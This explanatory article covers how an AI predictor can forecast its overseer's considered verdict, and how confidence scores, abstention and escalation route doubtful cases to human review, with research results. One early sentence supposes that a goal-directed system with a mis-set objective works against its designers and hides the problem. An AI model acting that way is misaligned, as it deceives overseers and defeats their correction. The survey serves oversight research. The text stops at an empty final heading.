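# Calibration, Abstention and Escalation When an AI Predicts Its Overseer's Considered Verdict

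## What the AI predicts, and the choice between deciding and asking

When an AI system acting for someone faces a decision, it can ask the person and wait, or forecast the answer and act on the forecast. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have studied forecasting since the mid-2010s because people cannot answer as many questions as an AI system can raise. The overseer is the person or panel with authority over the system. The predictor is the model that forecasts the overseer's considered verdict, which is the judgment the overseer would reach on a case after adequate time, information and discussion.

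The AI's forecasts are sometimes wrong, so acting on them is safe only to the extent that the AI can detect when a forecast may be wrong and refer those cases to people who will deliberate about them.

### The approval-directed agent

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a system in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates the rating that his overseer, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the predictor understands ordinary language, Arthur can ask it what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to score it.

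Christiano keeps the period of reflection short because someone who reflected for a very long time might end up with different priorities. A few hours at a desk is also close to real life and easier to predict.

Christiano contrasts approval-directed behaviour with goal-directed behaviour, in which a system picks whatever action best advances some objective. If designers get the objective slightly wrong, a capable goal-directed system works against them and has a reason to hide the problem. Christiano expects milder failures from Arthur. If Hugh rates actions lazily, Arthur behaves lazily, and somebody notices. But this approach also limits performance. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so an approval-directed chess program plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later turned a similar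 target into a training method. The agent learns from the reward for its next step alone, and the foresight comes from the overseer's estimate of that step's future usefulness.

Arthur's choice depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur puts a 1% chance on a bridge collapsing, and expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. To fix this, Christiano proposes that Hugh penalize a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. If Hugh rates stopping at a sound bridge 0.995, for example, then stopping has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505, and Arthur stops even though he is 99% sure the bridge will hold.

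Hugh could avoid forecasting errors by rating every action himself, but he does not have the time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student who wants video lectures that a careful reviewer would recommend. If it takes five hours of fact-checking to find the errors in one lecture, nobody can pay for millions of reviews. An agent may also make choices far faster than anyone can read about them. The AI can instead predict what Hugh would decide if he had assistants, powerful computers and more time per decision than anyone could spend in practice, which lets the real Hugh oversee many agents at once.

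### The human in the counterfactual loop

If Arthur never consults Hugh, the predictor has no actual event to forecast. Christiano addresses this problem in *Human in counterfactual loop*, also on Arbital. He starts from three familiar kinds of supervision. A system may run without a human, do what a human tells it ("human in the loop"), or act while a human watches and can override it ("human on the loop"). He then describes a fourth kind.

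1. The system reaches a point where it needs human feedback, and flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a tiny probability. Christiano suggests 0.001%, which is once in 100,000 flips.
2. On heads, the system gives a human the relevant context and asks for a judgment. The human can take a long time over it, and the answer may arrive well after the system has acted.
3. On tails, no human hears about the case.
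4. Either way, the system forecasts what the human would eventually say if the coin had come up heads, and acts as if the human had said it.

The coin gives the forecast a definite meaning. As long as the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land, predicting what Hugh would have said if someone had asked him is an ordinary conditional forecast of his answer given heads. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, describes another benefit of unpredictability. The cases that humans judge are a random draw from all the cases, so a predictor that does well on those cases must do well on the rest, and the same draws can serve as an audit.

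He sees two reasons not to lower the chance of heads to zero. Overseers who never judge anything forget how, and the predictor needs data. The amount it needs depends on how capable it is. A capable predictor that has heard Hugh say "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out that he would object to dropping them, without needing many examples of dropped boxes. A weak one may have to ask often, though many similar systems can share the answers.

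Christiano's case for the scheme is strongest when the predictor is strong. Errors are then rare, and the predicted judgment may be better than that of a real human in the loop, who has to answer quickly. The predicted overseer can even be a large group, since nobody is waiting for a reply. The prediction can also change with circumstances, without anyone rewriting a rule. Any failure can be traced either to a mistake by the predictor or to one that would have happened under human oversight anyway.

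Christiano claims less for a weak predictor. The system may make mistakes that a human would have caught, but it will not fail because its goals differ from the human's. It might still do better than a person who has to decide in a hurry or under emotional pressure. Christiano proposes testing this directly by recording the context of a decision, holding an extended deliberation, and seeing whether the AI or a human came closer to predicting the result.

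He concedes that the system "might err by failing to correctly predict what a human would approve of." In his summary of a research grant on the idea, the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), he makes preventing harm from such errors a condition of safety. Tracing failures does not remove the difficulty, because to learn that a particular failure was the predictor's mistake, someone has to find out what the human would have said, and on tails nobody has asked.

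In his essay on approval, Christiano doubts that ignorance of the overseer's wishes is a serious problem. He argues that simple misunderstandings should lead the agent, Arthur, to do nothing, and that the overseer, Hugh, can prevent deep ones by approving of the action "consult Hugh". But Arthur takes that action only when it predicts that Hugh would rate it highest, so the safeguard relies on the same predictor whose mistakes it is meant to catch. If Arthur is confident but wrong, it has no reason to consult Hugh. Christiano's partial answer is that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur ask even when it already knows the answer, so that it will also ask when it wrongly thinks it knows.

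### Flagging, coverage and selective risk

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month and its predictor would be wrong on 400 of them. At Christiano's rate, the coin sends a case to a human about once in ten months, and one that the predictor would get wrong about once in twenty years. Operators could pool many systems or raise the rate, but random draws would still find errors only in proportion to how common they are. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers whether the predictor's own output can help choose which questions people review when they can give feedback on only a few of the day's questions.

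The usual approach attaches a confidence score to each forecast, which should be higher when the forecast is more likely to be right. When the score is too low, or the case looks unlike those the overseer has judged before, the predictor abstains and issues no forecast. The system escalates these flagged cases to a stronger judge, which may be another model, and ultimately to human deliberation. In all other cases, called accepted cases, the system acts on the forecast without human deliberation. A wrong forecast on an accepted case is an unflagged error.

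The idea is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's work in 1970 on the "reject option", which weighed the cost of a classifier's mistakes against the cost of declining to classify. In the modern notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a predictor f comes with a selector g. On case x, g(x) = 1 means that the system accepts the forecast and g(x) = 0 means that it abstains. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

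- Coverage = P(g(x) = 1), the share of all cases that the system accepts.
- Selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], the average loss on accepted cases, where y is the true answer. If an error counts as 1 and a correct forecast as 0, this is the error rate among accepted cases.

A stricter selector lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are any good, lowers selective risk as well.

A predictor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the forecasts it marks 90% are correct. Calibration is useful, but it does not guarantee that the scores separate correct forecasts from wrong ones. A predictor that is right on 9,600 cases out of 10,000 and gives all 10,000 a confidence of 96% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help identify the 400 errors.

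### Where the 400 errors fall

Suppose a panel can deliberate on 500 of the 10,000 cases each month. At five hours a case, as in the lecture example, that takes 2,500 hours, counting one reviewer per case. All 10,000 would take 50,000 hours, or more than 300 people working full time. So the system flags 500 cases for the panel and accepts the other 9,500. The value of flagging then depends on how many of the 400 errors are among those 500 cases.

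| How the system picks the 500 | Errors the panel sees | Unflagged errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores that track errors well | 300 | 100 | 1.05% |
| Confidence scores that track errors poorly | 40 | 360 | 3.8% |
| At random | 20 (on average) | 380 | 4.0% |

In every row the predictor's accuracy is 96% and the flag rate is 5%. An operator who knows only those two numbers cannot tell whether the panel catches three quarters of the errors or a tenth of them. The panel's results alone don't settle this either. If it overturns 40 of the 500 forecasts it reviews, the scores may be poor, or the predictor may make few mistakes. The example gives the total number of errors as 400, but a real operator would have to estimate it by deliberating on some of the cases that the system accepted.

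The gap can determine whether the system is worth running. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rates a system with a formula in which each correct answer adds 1 − τ, each error subtracts τ and abstaining adds nothing. The average over all cases is coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ), so τ is the accuracy at which acting on forecasts breaks even. If τ is 0.97, one error cancels about 32 correct forecasts. With the good scores, the system gains 0.95 × (0.9895 − 0.97), or about 0.019 per case. With the poor ones, it loses about 0.007 per case, and the operator would do better never to act on a forecast.

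### Quick preferences and considered verdicts

These calculations depend on knowing which forecasts were wrong, which requires the overseer's considered verdicts. Researchers seldom have those verdicts. Most experiments on abstention and escalation measure agreement with quick human preferences or with a benchmark's supplied answers.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model called JEV settles the comparisons it is confident about and passes the others to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, JEV passed 31% of them to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmarks' labels, which have mixed origins in the larger benchmark. Human adjudicators reviewed only labels that one of the two models disputed, within a subset of 990 items. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers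 a statistical guarantee of agreement with human annotators, so the guarantee's value depends on the quality of their labels.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, comes closer to the considered verdict in theory. In an appendix, Lail defines an annotator's underlying score as the one "they would settle on given unlimited care", and treats the label the annotator gives as that score plus random noise. However, the experiment on real human labels uses crowdsourced judgments of sentence pairs, with 100 labels per pair. Averaging that many labels removes random noise, but it would not remove an error that haste leads most annotators to make.

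There is some reason to expect errors of that kind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled view on value-laden questions and form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When they dropped the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many simple comparisons of quality reflect stable preferences.

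Deliberation also changes minds. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reviews the method and reports that substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon. A predictor that has learned people's first reactions could predict those well and still miss the considered verdict in the cases where deliberation changes it.

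Evans and colleagues made a rare direct attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who estimated the probability that a numerical comparison or a politician's statement was true, first within seconds and then with more time. Compared with always guessing 50%, the best simple method reduced the mean squared error in predicting slow answers from 0.138 to 0.098 for numerical questions, but only from 0.137 to 0.123 for political statements. Evans and colleagues judged the dataset poorly suited to testing such methods, partly because the fast and slow answers were too similar. Even the slow answers took at most about eight minutes.

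*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) is a newer test with a clearer shift to predict. It used data on 526 American voters in a 2019 deliberative poll, and had five language models play those voters before and after reading balanced briefings. On questions about the opposing party, the real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Three other models' voters became less hostile, but by five to seven times too much, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

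None of the five models is current. The main test gave them only the briefings, while the voters had also met for structured discussion. Simulating a stranger from 13 demographic facts is also harder than predicting the verdicts of one overseer whose past verdicts are available. Still, GPT-5.1 had reproduced the voters' opinions from before the deliberation, so a check against those opinions alone would have missed the failure.

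## Scoring how sure the predictor is

An operator who can send 500 out of 10,000 cases to a panel can use a confidence score to rank them, with the most likely mistakes first. The system must compute this score without knowing the considered verdict, so every score relies on an indirect sign of error, such as a probability near 50% or an answer that changes when the question is reworded. Most of the research tests language models as judges, where the model reads a question and two responses and predicts which response people would prefer. An overseer's choice between two actions has the same form.

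### Where the scores come from

The score that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigns to its own verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single letter, A or B, the operator can rescale the probabilities of those two letters to sum to 1 and use the larger one as the confidence score. However, *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that these probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

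Stated confidence works with any model. The model is prompted to give a number along with its verdict, for example from 0 for a total guess to 1 for certainty.

Operators can also measure agreement by running the same case through the model several times and taking the share of answers that match the most common one. They can rely on random sampling to vary the answers, or change the prompt by reordering the options or adding different examples. For free-text answers, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. These repeated runs multiply the compute needed per case.

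The remaining option is to train a separate model to predict the predictor's errors. Researchers collect past forecasts, mark each one right or wrong, and train the separate model to predict the mark from the text of the case or from the predictor's internal activity. If the marks have to come from considered verdicts, the overseer has to deliberate on every case used for training.

### Calibration and ranking

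Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from being calibrated. It sorts forecasts into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. A score of zero is perfect, but the score depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

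AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct forecasts above errors. It is the chance that a randomly drawn error has lower confidence than a randomly drawn correct forecast, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. The earlier predictor, which gave every case 96% confidence and was right on 96% of them, has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison between an error and a correct forecast is a tie. Another predictor might be right on 80% of cases, and report 99% on every case it gets right and 98% on every case it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and an operator could find every error by escalating the cases scored 98%. But its average confidence is 98.8% and its accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is about 0.19.

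Choosing 500 cases for a panel requires only a good ranking of cases by confidence. Calibration matters when the system uses the confidence score as a probability, as Christiano's agent Arthur does when he weighs a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse.

Calibration is also much easier to repair. An operator can use some labelled cases to fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities. If the curve always rises, the cases stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Hayes and colleagues applied one such curve, Platt scaling, to language models' stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034, while AUROC stayed at 0.610.

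Even this repair can fail on new cases. Li and colleagues fitted a correction to the judge JEV's probabilities using small samples from three benchmarks. On held-out cases, the correction improved the probabilities on one benchmark and made them worse on the other two. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that an overfitted curve can also damage the ranking by giving different raw scores the same value.

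Errors in the labels can distort both measures. On HaluEval, a benchmark of answers that may contain fabrications, JEV's probabilities initially looked slightly better than GPT-6's. Li and colleagues then had a person check the disputed labels for 240 of the answers. With the corrected labels, GPT-6's squared error was about half of JEV's (0.032 against 0.062). Hastily made labels could similarly mislead an operator about which score best predicts considered verdicts.

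### Simulated Annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi proposed a score based on agreement in *Trust or Escalate*. They observed that people who collect human judgments usually ask several annotators and trust the result only when the annotators agree. Simulated Annotators imitates this with one model:

1. Collect K past choices from each of N annotators.
2. For each annotator, show the model that person's K choices followed by the new case, and record the probability it gives each verdict.
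3. Average the N probabilities for each verdict. The verdict with the highest average is the forecast, and that average is its confidence.

In symbols, the confidence on case x is

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, annotator j's examples).

If five simulated annotators assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 to verdict A, the forecast is A with confidence 0.65, the average of the five. An overseeing panel could use its own members' past verdicts as the examples.

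Jung, Brahman and Choi tested the method with K = N = 5 on GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old. Using the method instead of the model's own token probability reduced ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests to a chat assistant, and from 0.196 to 0.039 on TL;DR, a set of summaries. Ranking improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.642 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval and from 0.731 to 0.755 on TL;DR.

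In another version, coin flips replaced the annotators' choices. ECE still fell to 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR, about 85% and 75% of the full improvement. Most of the calibration gain therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from information about what particular people prefer. Real choices did matter for ranking on TL;DR, where the coin-flip version's AUROC was only 0.734.

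A version that used the majority's choices instead of individual ones did almost as well as the full method, so an overseer who has kept only a single record of final verdicts could still use that version.

### Bidirectional Preference Entropy

Language models that compare two responses often favour the one in a particular position, either first or second. A model with this bias can give a wrong verdict a high probability. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) designed Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE) to expose such cases by having the model compare the responses in both orders.

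Take two responses, R and S. The operator first shows R before S and records the probability p₁ that the model prefers R. The operator then shows S before R and records the probability p₂ that the model prefers R. The average is p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2, the forecast is whichever response the average favours, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the average:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

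Entropy is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when the average is 0.5, and falls to 0 as the average approaches 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the model gives R a probability of 0.95 when R comes first, but only 0.20 when R comes second. Then:

- p̄ = (0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575
- s = −(0.575 × ln 0.575 + 0.425 × ln 0.425) = 0.318 + 0.364 = 0.682

The score is close to the maximum, so this case would be among the first to go to a person. An operator who used only the first order would have seen 95% confidence. If the model had given R a probability of 0.95 in both orders, the score would have been about 0.20.

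Ranking cases by entropy, from most to least uncertain, gives the same order as ranking them by how close p̄ is to 0.5, so any improvement in ranking comes from asking twice and averaging.

Badshah and colleagues compared BPE with other scores on sets of human preferences. These are their results for Llama-3.1-70B, with ECE followed by AUROC:

| Score | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
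| Stated confidence | 0.096 / 0.484 | 0.059 / 0.485 | 0.073 / 0.472 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.185 / 0.741 | 0.092 / 0.752 | 0.138 / 0.735 |
| BPE | 0.145 / 0.744 | 0.062 / 0.761 | 0.112 / 0.736 |

Stated confidence has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on every benchmark, but it is no better than chance at distinguishing wrong judgments from correct ones. An operator who chose a score by ECE alone would therefore choose one that does not help find mistakes. The three Qwen2.5 judges in the study had the same weakness. Across all four judges and three benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.450 to 0.502, and that of BPE from 0.685 to 0.822.

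Much of BPE's advantage over stated confidence comes simply from using token probabilities. For Llama, asking in both orders improved AUROC by less than 0.01. It helped more in other cases, such as Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, where it raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.777.

BPE also ranked errors better than Simulated Annotators did, but the way they were compared favours BPE. Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of five simulated annotators, while the original method averages their probabilities. Five votes between two options allow only three levels of confidence (0.6, 0.8 and 1), so many cases tie.

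Agreement among repeated answers was an even worse guide to correctness. Asking Qwen2.5-7B the same MT-Bench question five times and taking the majority answer gave 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for BPE. But the level of agreement among the five answers had an AUROC of 0.413, so wrong answers tended to have more agreement than correct ones.

When a judge grades each response separately, the gap between the two grades can substitute for a probability. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) averages the gap over both orders of the responses and fits a curve from gap size to the chance that a person would agree with the judge. The fitted probabilities were roughly calibrated for most judges and datasets, though each combination of judge and dataset needed its own curve.

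Asking in both orders cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes in both orders. For example, models can prefer the more elaborately written response in either position, even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.76 on pairs built to exploit this preference, compared with 0.84 when both responses had the same style. BPE was also weak on JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where its AUROC was below 0.6 for both of the Qwen judges that Badshah and colleagues tried.

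### Stated confidence in newer models

The poor results for stated confidence come from Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, which date from 2024. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 to report a probability for every possible verdict, and its answers had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench, 0.907 on JudgeBench and 0.831 on HaluEval. Its stated confidence predicted its errors well, even on JudgeBench, where BPE had done badly with the older models.

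Asking for a probability for each option may improve calibration. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out. The AI's action tokens had an average probability of 0.97, but it chose correctly only 53% of the time. When they separately asked the AI for its beliefs about all the candidate pieces, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.15. These stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.65, the highest of the signals they compared.

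The models became less certain as the person's instructions became vaguer. But when the set contained other pieces easily confused with the right one, their error rate rose from 19% to 50% while their stated uncertainty barely changed. Abstaining when stated uncertainty is high would therefore leave most of these errors among the accepted cases.

Task type can matter as much as the model. Li and colleagues also tested judges on detecting fabrications in general-purpose responses without a reference document. JEV matched the human labels 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.498. GPT-5.4 matched them 56% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96. They did not run GPT-6 on this task. Many questions an overseer would deliberate on, such as whether a plan is wise, also have no reference to check against. A good AUROC on a benchmark with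 clear answers is therefore weak evidence about those questions, and an operator would need to measure AUROC on the overseer's past verdicts.

### Training a separate model to find errors

A predictor's internal activity may contain signs of uncertainty that do not appear in its output. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, looked for these signs with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. They fitted the weights to predict whether each verdict was correct.

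The probe improved calibration far more than ranking. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, ECE fell from 0.145 with stated confidence to 0.077 with the probe, but AUROC was 0.58 with both. On the easier RewardBench, the probe's confidence estimates were too low, and its ECE was usually worse than with stated confidence. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell use of their models rarely give.

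Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, trained a model directly on ranking. Threshold methods such as the one in *Trust or Escalate* assume that disagreement with humans falls as confidence rises, but Jin and colleagues found that this often fails. With Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, for instance, raising the threshold on Simulated Annotators' confidence did not reliably raise agreement with people. A stricter threshold could even increase the error rate among accepted cases.

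Their estimator starts from the same material as Simulated Annotators. It prompts the judge with every subset of each annotator's examples, which makes 155 prompts per case for five annotators with five examples each, and feeds the resulting probabilities into a small neural network that outputs a confidence C. Training uses pairs of cases. In each pair, the judge agreed with people on case i and disagreed with them on case j. The network incurs a loss unless

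C(i) ≥ C(j) + γ,

where γ is a margin. If γ is 0, the average loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is 1 − AUROC apart from ties.

A larger margin is harder to achieve on the training pairs, but it makes the ranking more likely to hold on new cases. Jin and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound. With high probability, the share of new pairs in the wrong order is at most the loss on the training pairs plus a penalty that shrinks as the margin and the number of pairs grow. Their training alternates between improving the network and choosing the margin that minimizes an approximation of this sum.

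With Llama3-70B as the judge, the estimator achieved an AUROC of 0.705 on AlpacaEval and 0.787 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.616 and 0.735 for Simulated Annotators. Training on the same pairs without the margin method gave 0.673 and 0.752, so both the learning and the margin contributed. Rankings also became more consistent, and in the Chatbot Arena example agreement rose steadily with confidence. However, the bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. It also applies only to the average over all pairs, so errors could still cluster at the top of the confidence scale.

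Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio, which scores confidence in an answer using only the text of the question and the answer. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to label answers as correct or incorrect, using 32,419 answers that seven models had given to questions from 20 benchmarks. The probability it gives to "correct" is the confidence score. On 1,953 held-out answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the answering models' own stated confidence.

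A score could achieve part of that result just by tracking how hard the questions are. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not, and Pinocchio still tended to rank the correct answers higher. Adding or removing words like "maybe" hardly changed its performance, which suggests that it does not depend only on hedging. Its AUROC drops to 0.813 when the input leaves out both the question's benchmark and the model that wrote the answer. That figure is probably a better estimate for an overseer's cases, which do not come with a benchmark's name.

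Pinocchio also worked on thirteen models, including GPT-6, whose answers were not in its training data. Its average AUROC on them was 0.814. Its probabilities were less reliable, with an average ECE of 0.259 on four of these models, but 100 labelled examples per model reduced this to 0.058. The ranking transferred well only because the training data included weaker models. When Hayes and colleagues trained it on only four strong models, the average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649.

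Getting enough labels is the main obstacle to using such a system for considered verdicts. At five hours a case, 32,419 verdicts would take about 162,000 hours of deliberation. The roughly 3,000 labelled examples that Jin and colleagues used for each dataset would take 15,000 hours. Recalibrating an existing score with 100 verdicts would take 500 hours, but would leave its ranking of cases mostly unchanged. An accurate predictor makes the problem worse because it provides few errors to learn from. With a 4% error rate, it would make only about 120 mistakes in 3,000 cases.

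### Training the predictor to abstain

Instead of computing a score and applying a threshold, developers can train the predictor to abstain. The TruthRL method, for example, gives a model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Models trained this way often make fewer errors than models with a threshold added afterwards. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates where this advantage comes from.

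A fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed, since any model can lower its error rate by answering less. At the same coverage, a method can leave fewer errors among accepted cases either by getting more answers right or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. If r₀ is the original model's error rate on all cases and c is coverage, the selective risk is

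r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of accepted cases. G_dis is the share of withheld cases that the original model would have got wrong.

In the earlier example, the predictor was wrong on 400 of 10,000 cases, and with good confidence scores, 300 of those errors were among the 500 flagged cases. So r₀ is 0.04, c is 0.95, G_dis is 300/500 = 0.6 and G_ans is 0, which gives a selective risk of 1.05%. Suppose training also corrects 50 of the 100 unflagged errors and introduces no new ones. G_ans becomes 50/9,500 and the risk halves to 0.53%, though the system is no better at recognizing its mistakes.

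Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in practice. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with TruthRL and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined to answer wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's average token probability, but 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. Compared with the semantic entropy threshold, TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers.

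They then trained the models only to answer correctly, and added a confidence threshold afterwards. With a probe as the confidence score, this approach had a lower average error rate at the same coverage than each of the three abstention-training methods tested. Its average lead over TruthRL was about 1.5 percentage points and came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly ahead on average. The experiments used small models and questions with settled answers, so they don't show whether the result holds for large models or for verdicts that depend on values.

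A separate threshold also lets the operator control how many cases reach people. If half the panel is away for a month, the operator can change the threshold the same day. Training gave much less control. When Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining, coverage moved by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

Training for accuracy also often made the model's own signals of uncertainty less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, whose token probabilities and semantic entropy became noticeably worse at ranking errors. The probe remained informative because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model. An operator who updates the predictor but keeps the old confidence score may therefore get fewer errors overall but accept a larger share of them.

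## Separating the predictor's ignorance from disagreement among overseers

A predictor may forecast that half of a panel would approve an action because it has good evidence that the panel is split, or because it has almost no evidence about what the panel thinks. Researchers call a real division among overseers aleatoric uncertainty and the predictor's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. More verdicts of the same kind reduce the predictor's ignorance but do not remove the division.

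Entropy does not distinguish the predictor's ignorance from disagreement among overseers, because every 50/50 forecast has the same entropy, whatever its cause. A system that escalates the cases with the highest entropy will therefore use some of the panel's time to confirm splits that earlier verdicts had already established.

### The trouble with majority labels

Disagreement also distorts the usual test of calibration, which counts a forecast as right if it matches the majority. Suppose 60% of a panel approves in every case, and a predictor forecasts 60% approval each time. The test counts every forecast as right, so accuracy is 100% while confidence is 60%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. The predictor could improve that score only by overstating how much the panel agrees.

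In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that annotators label by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators chose pairs that had divided earlier annotators and collected 100 new labels for each. On one part of the dataset, a predictor that reported the exact share of people choosing each label had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an older language model, had a better ECE of 0.14. Recalibration cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its forecasts and people's label shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

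Baan and colleagues recommend comparing each forecast with the full distribution of human labels for that case. This requires many labels per case, which will rarely be available when an overseer spends hours on each verdict.

### Lail's model

Lail starts from the same idea, that a judge should forecast a distribution of verdicts, and adds a measure of how much evidence supports the forecast. The model works in four steps:

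1. A language model forecasts the share of overseers who would give each verdict. Call this forecast q.
2. A regression gives the forecast a trust λ, measured in labels. If λ is 5, the forecast counts for as much as five actual verdicts.
3. The forecast and the trust together define a belief about the true shares p. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters λq, which for two verdicts is a beta distribution.
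4. Each actual verdict adds 1 to the matching parameter. With n verdicts and counts c, the parameters become λq + c, and the updated forecast is m = (λq + c)/(λ + n).

The regression computes log λ from features of the case, such as how much the forecast varies between wordings of the prompt and how closely the case resembles labelled ones. Lail fits it to labels already collected, so the judge's forecasts get less trust on the kinds of case where they have been inaccurate.

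The entropy of the updated forecast then splits exactly into two terms:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

E[H(p)], the average entropy of the distributions p that the predictor's belief still allows, measures disagreement among overseers. I(y; p), the information that one more verdict y is expected to give about p, measures the predictor's ignorance.

With a 50/50 forecast, a trust of five labels and no actual verdicts, both parameters are 2.5. The belief about the share who approve then has a standard deviation of √(0.25/6) ≈ 0.20, so the true share could easily be 30% or 70%. After 25 approvals and 25 rejections, both parameters are 27.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.25/56) ≈ 0.07. The table adds an unlabelled case with an 80/20 forecast and the same trust. Its last column uses Lail's formula for the expected drop in squared error from one more verdict, (1 − Σm²)/(λ + n + 1)².

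| Case | Entropy | Disagreement | Ignorance | Value of one more verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50, no verdicts | 0.693 | 0.603 | 0.090 | 0.0139 |
| 50/50, after 25 approvals and 25 rejections | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| 80/20, no verdicts | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.084 | 0.0089 |

Ranking by entropy puts the 80/20 case last, even though a verdict on it is worth more than 50 times as much as another verdict on the established split.

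These numbers are only as accurate as the belief they are computed from. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns that the ignorance term is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and can be far off. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the disagreement term is correct, but only on average over the cases that receive the same forecast.

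### Dice and sentence pairs

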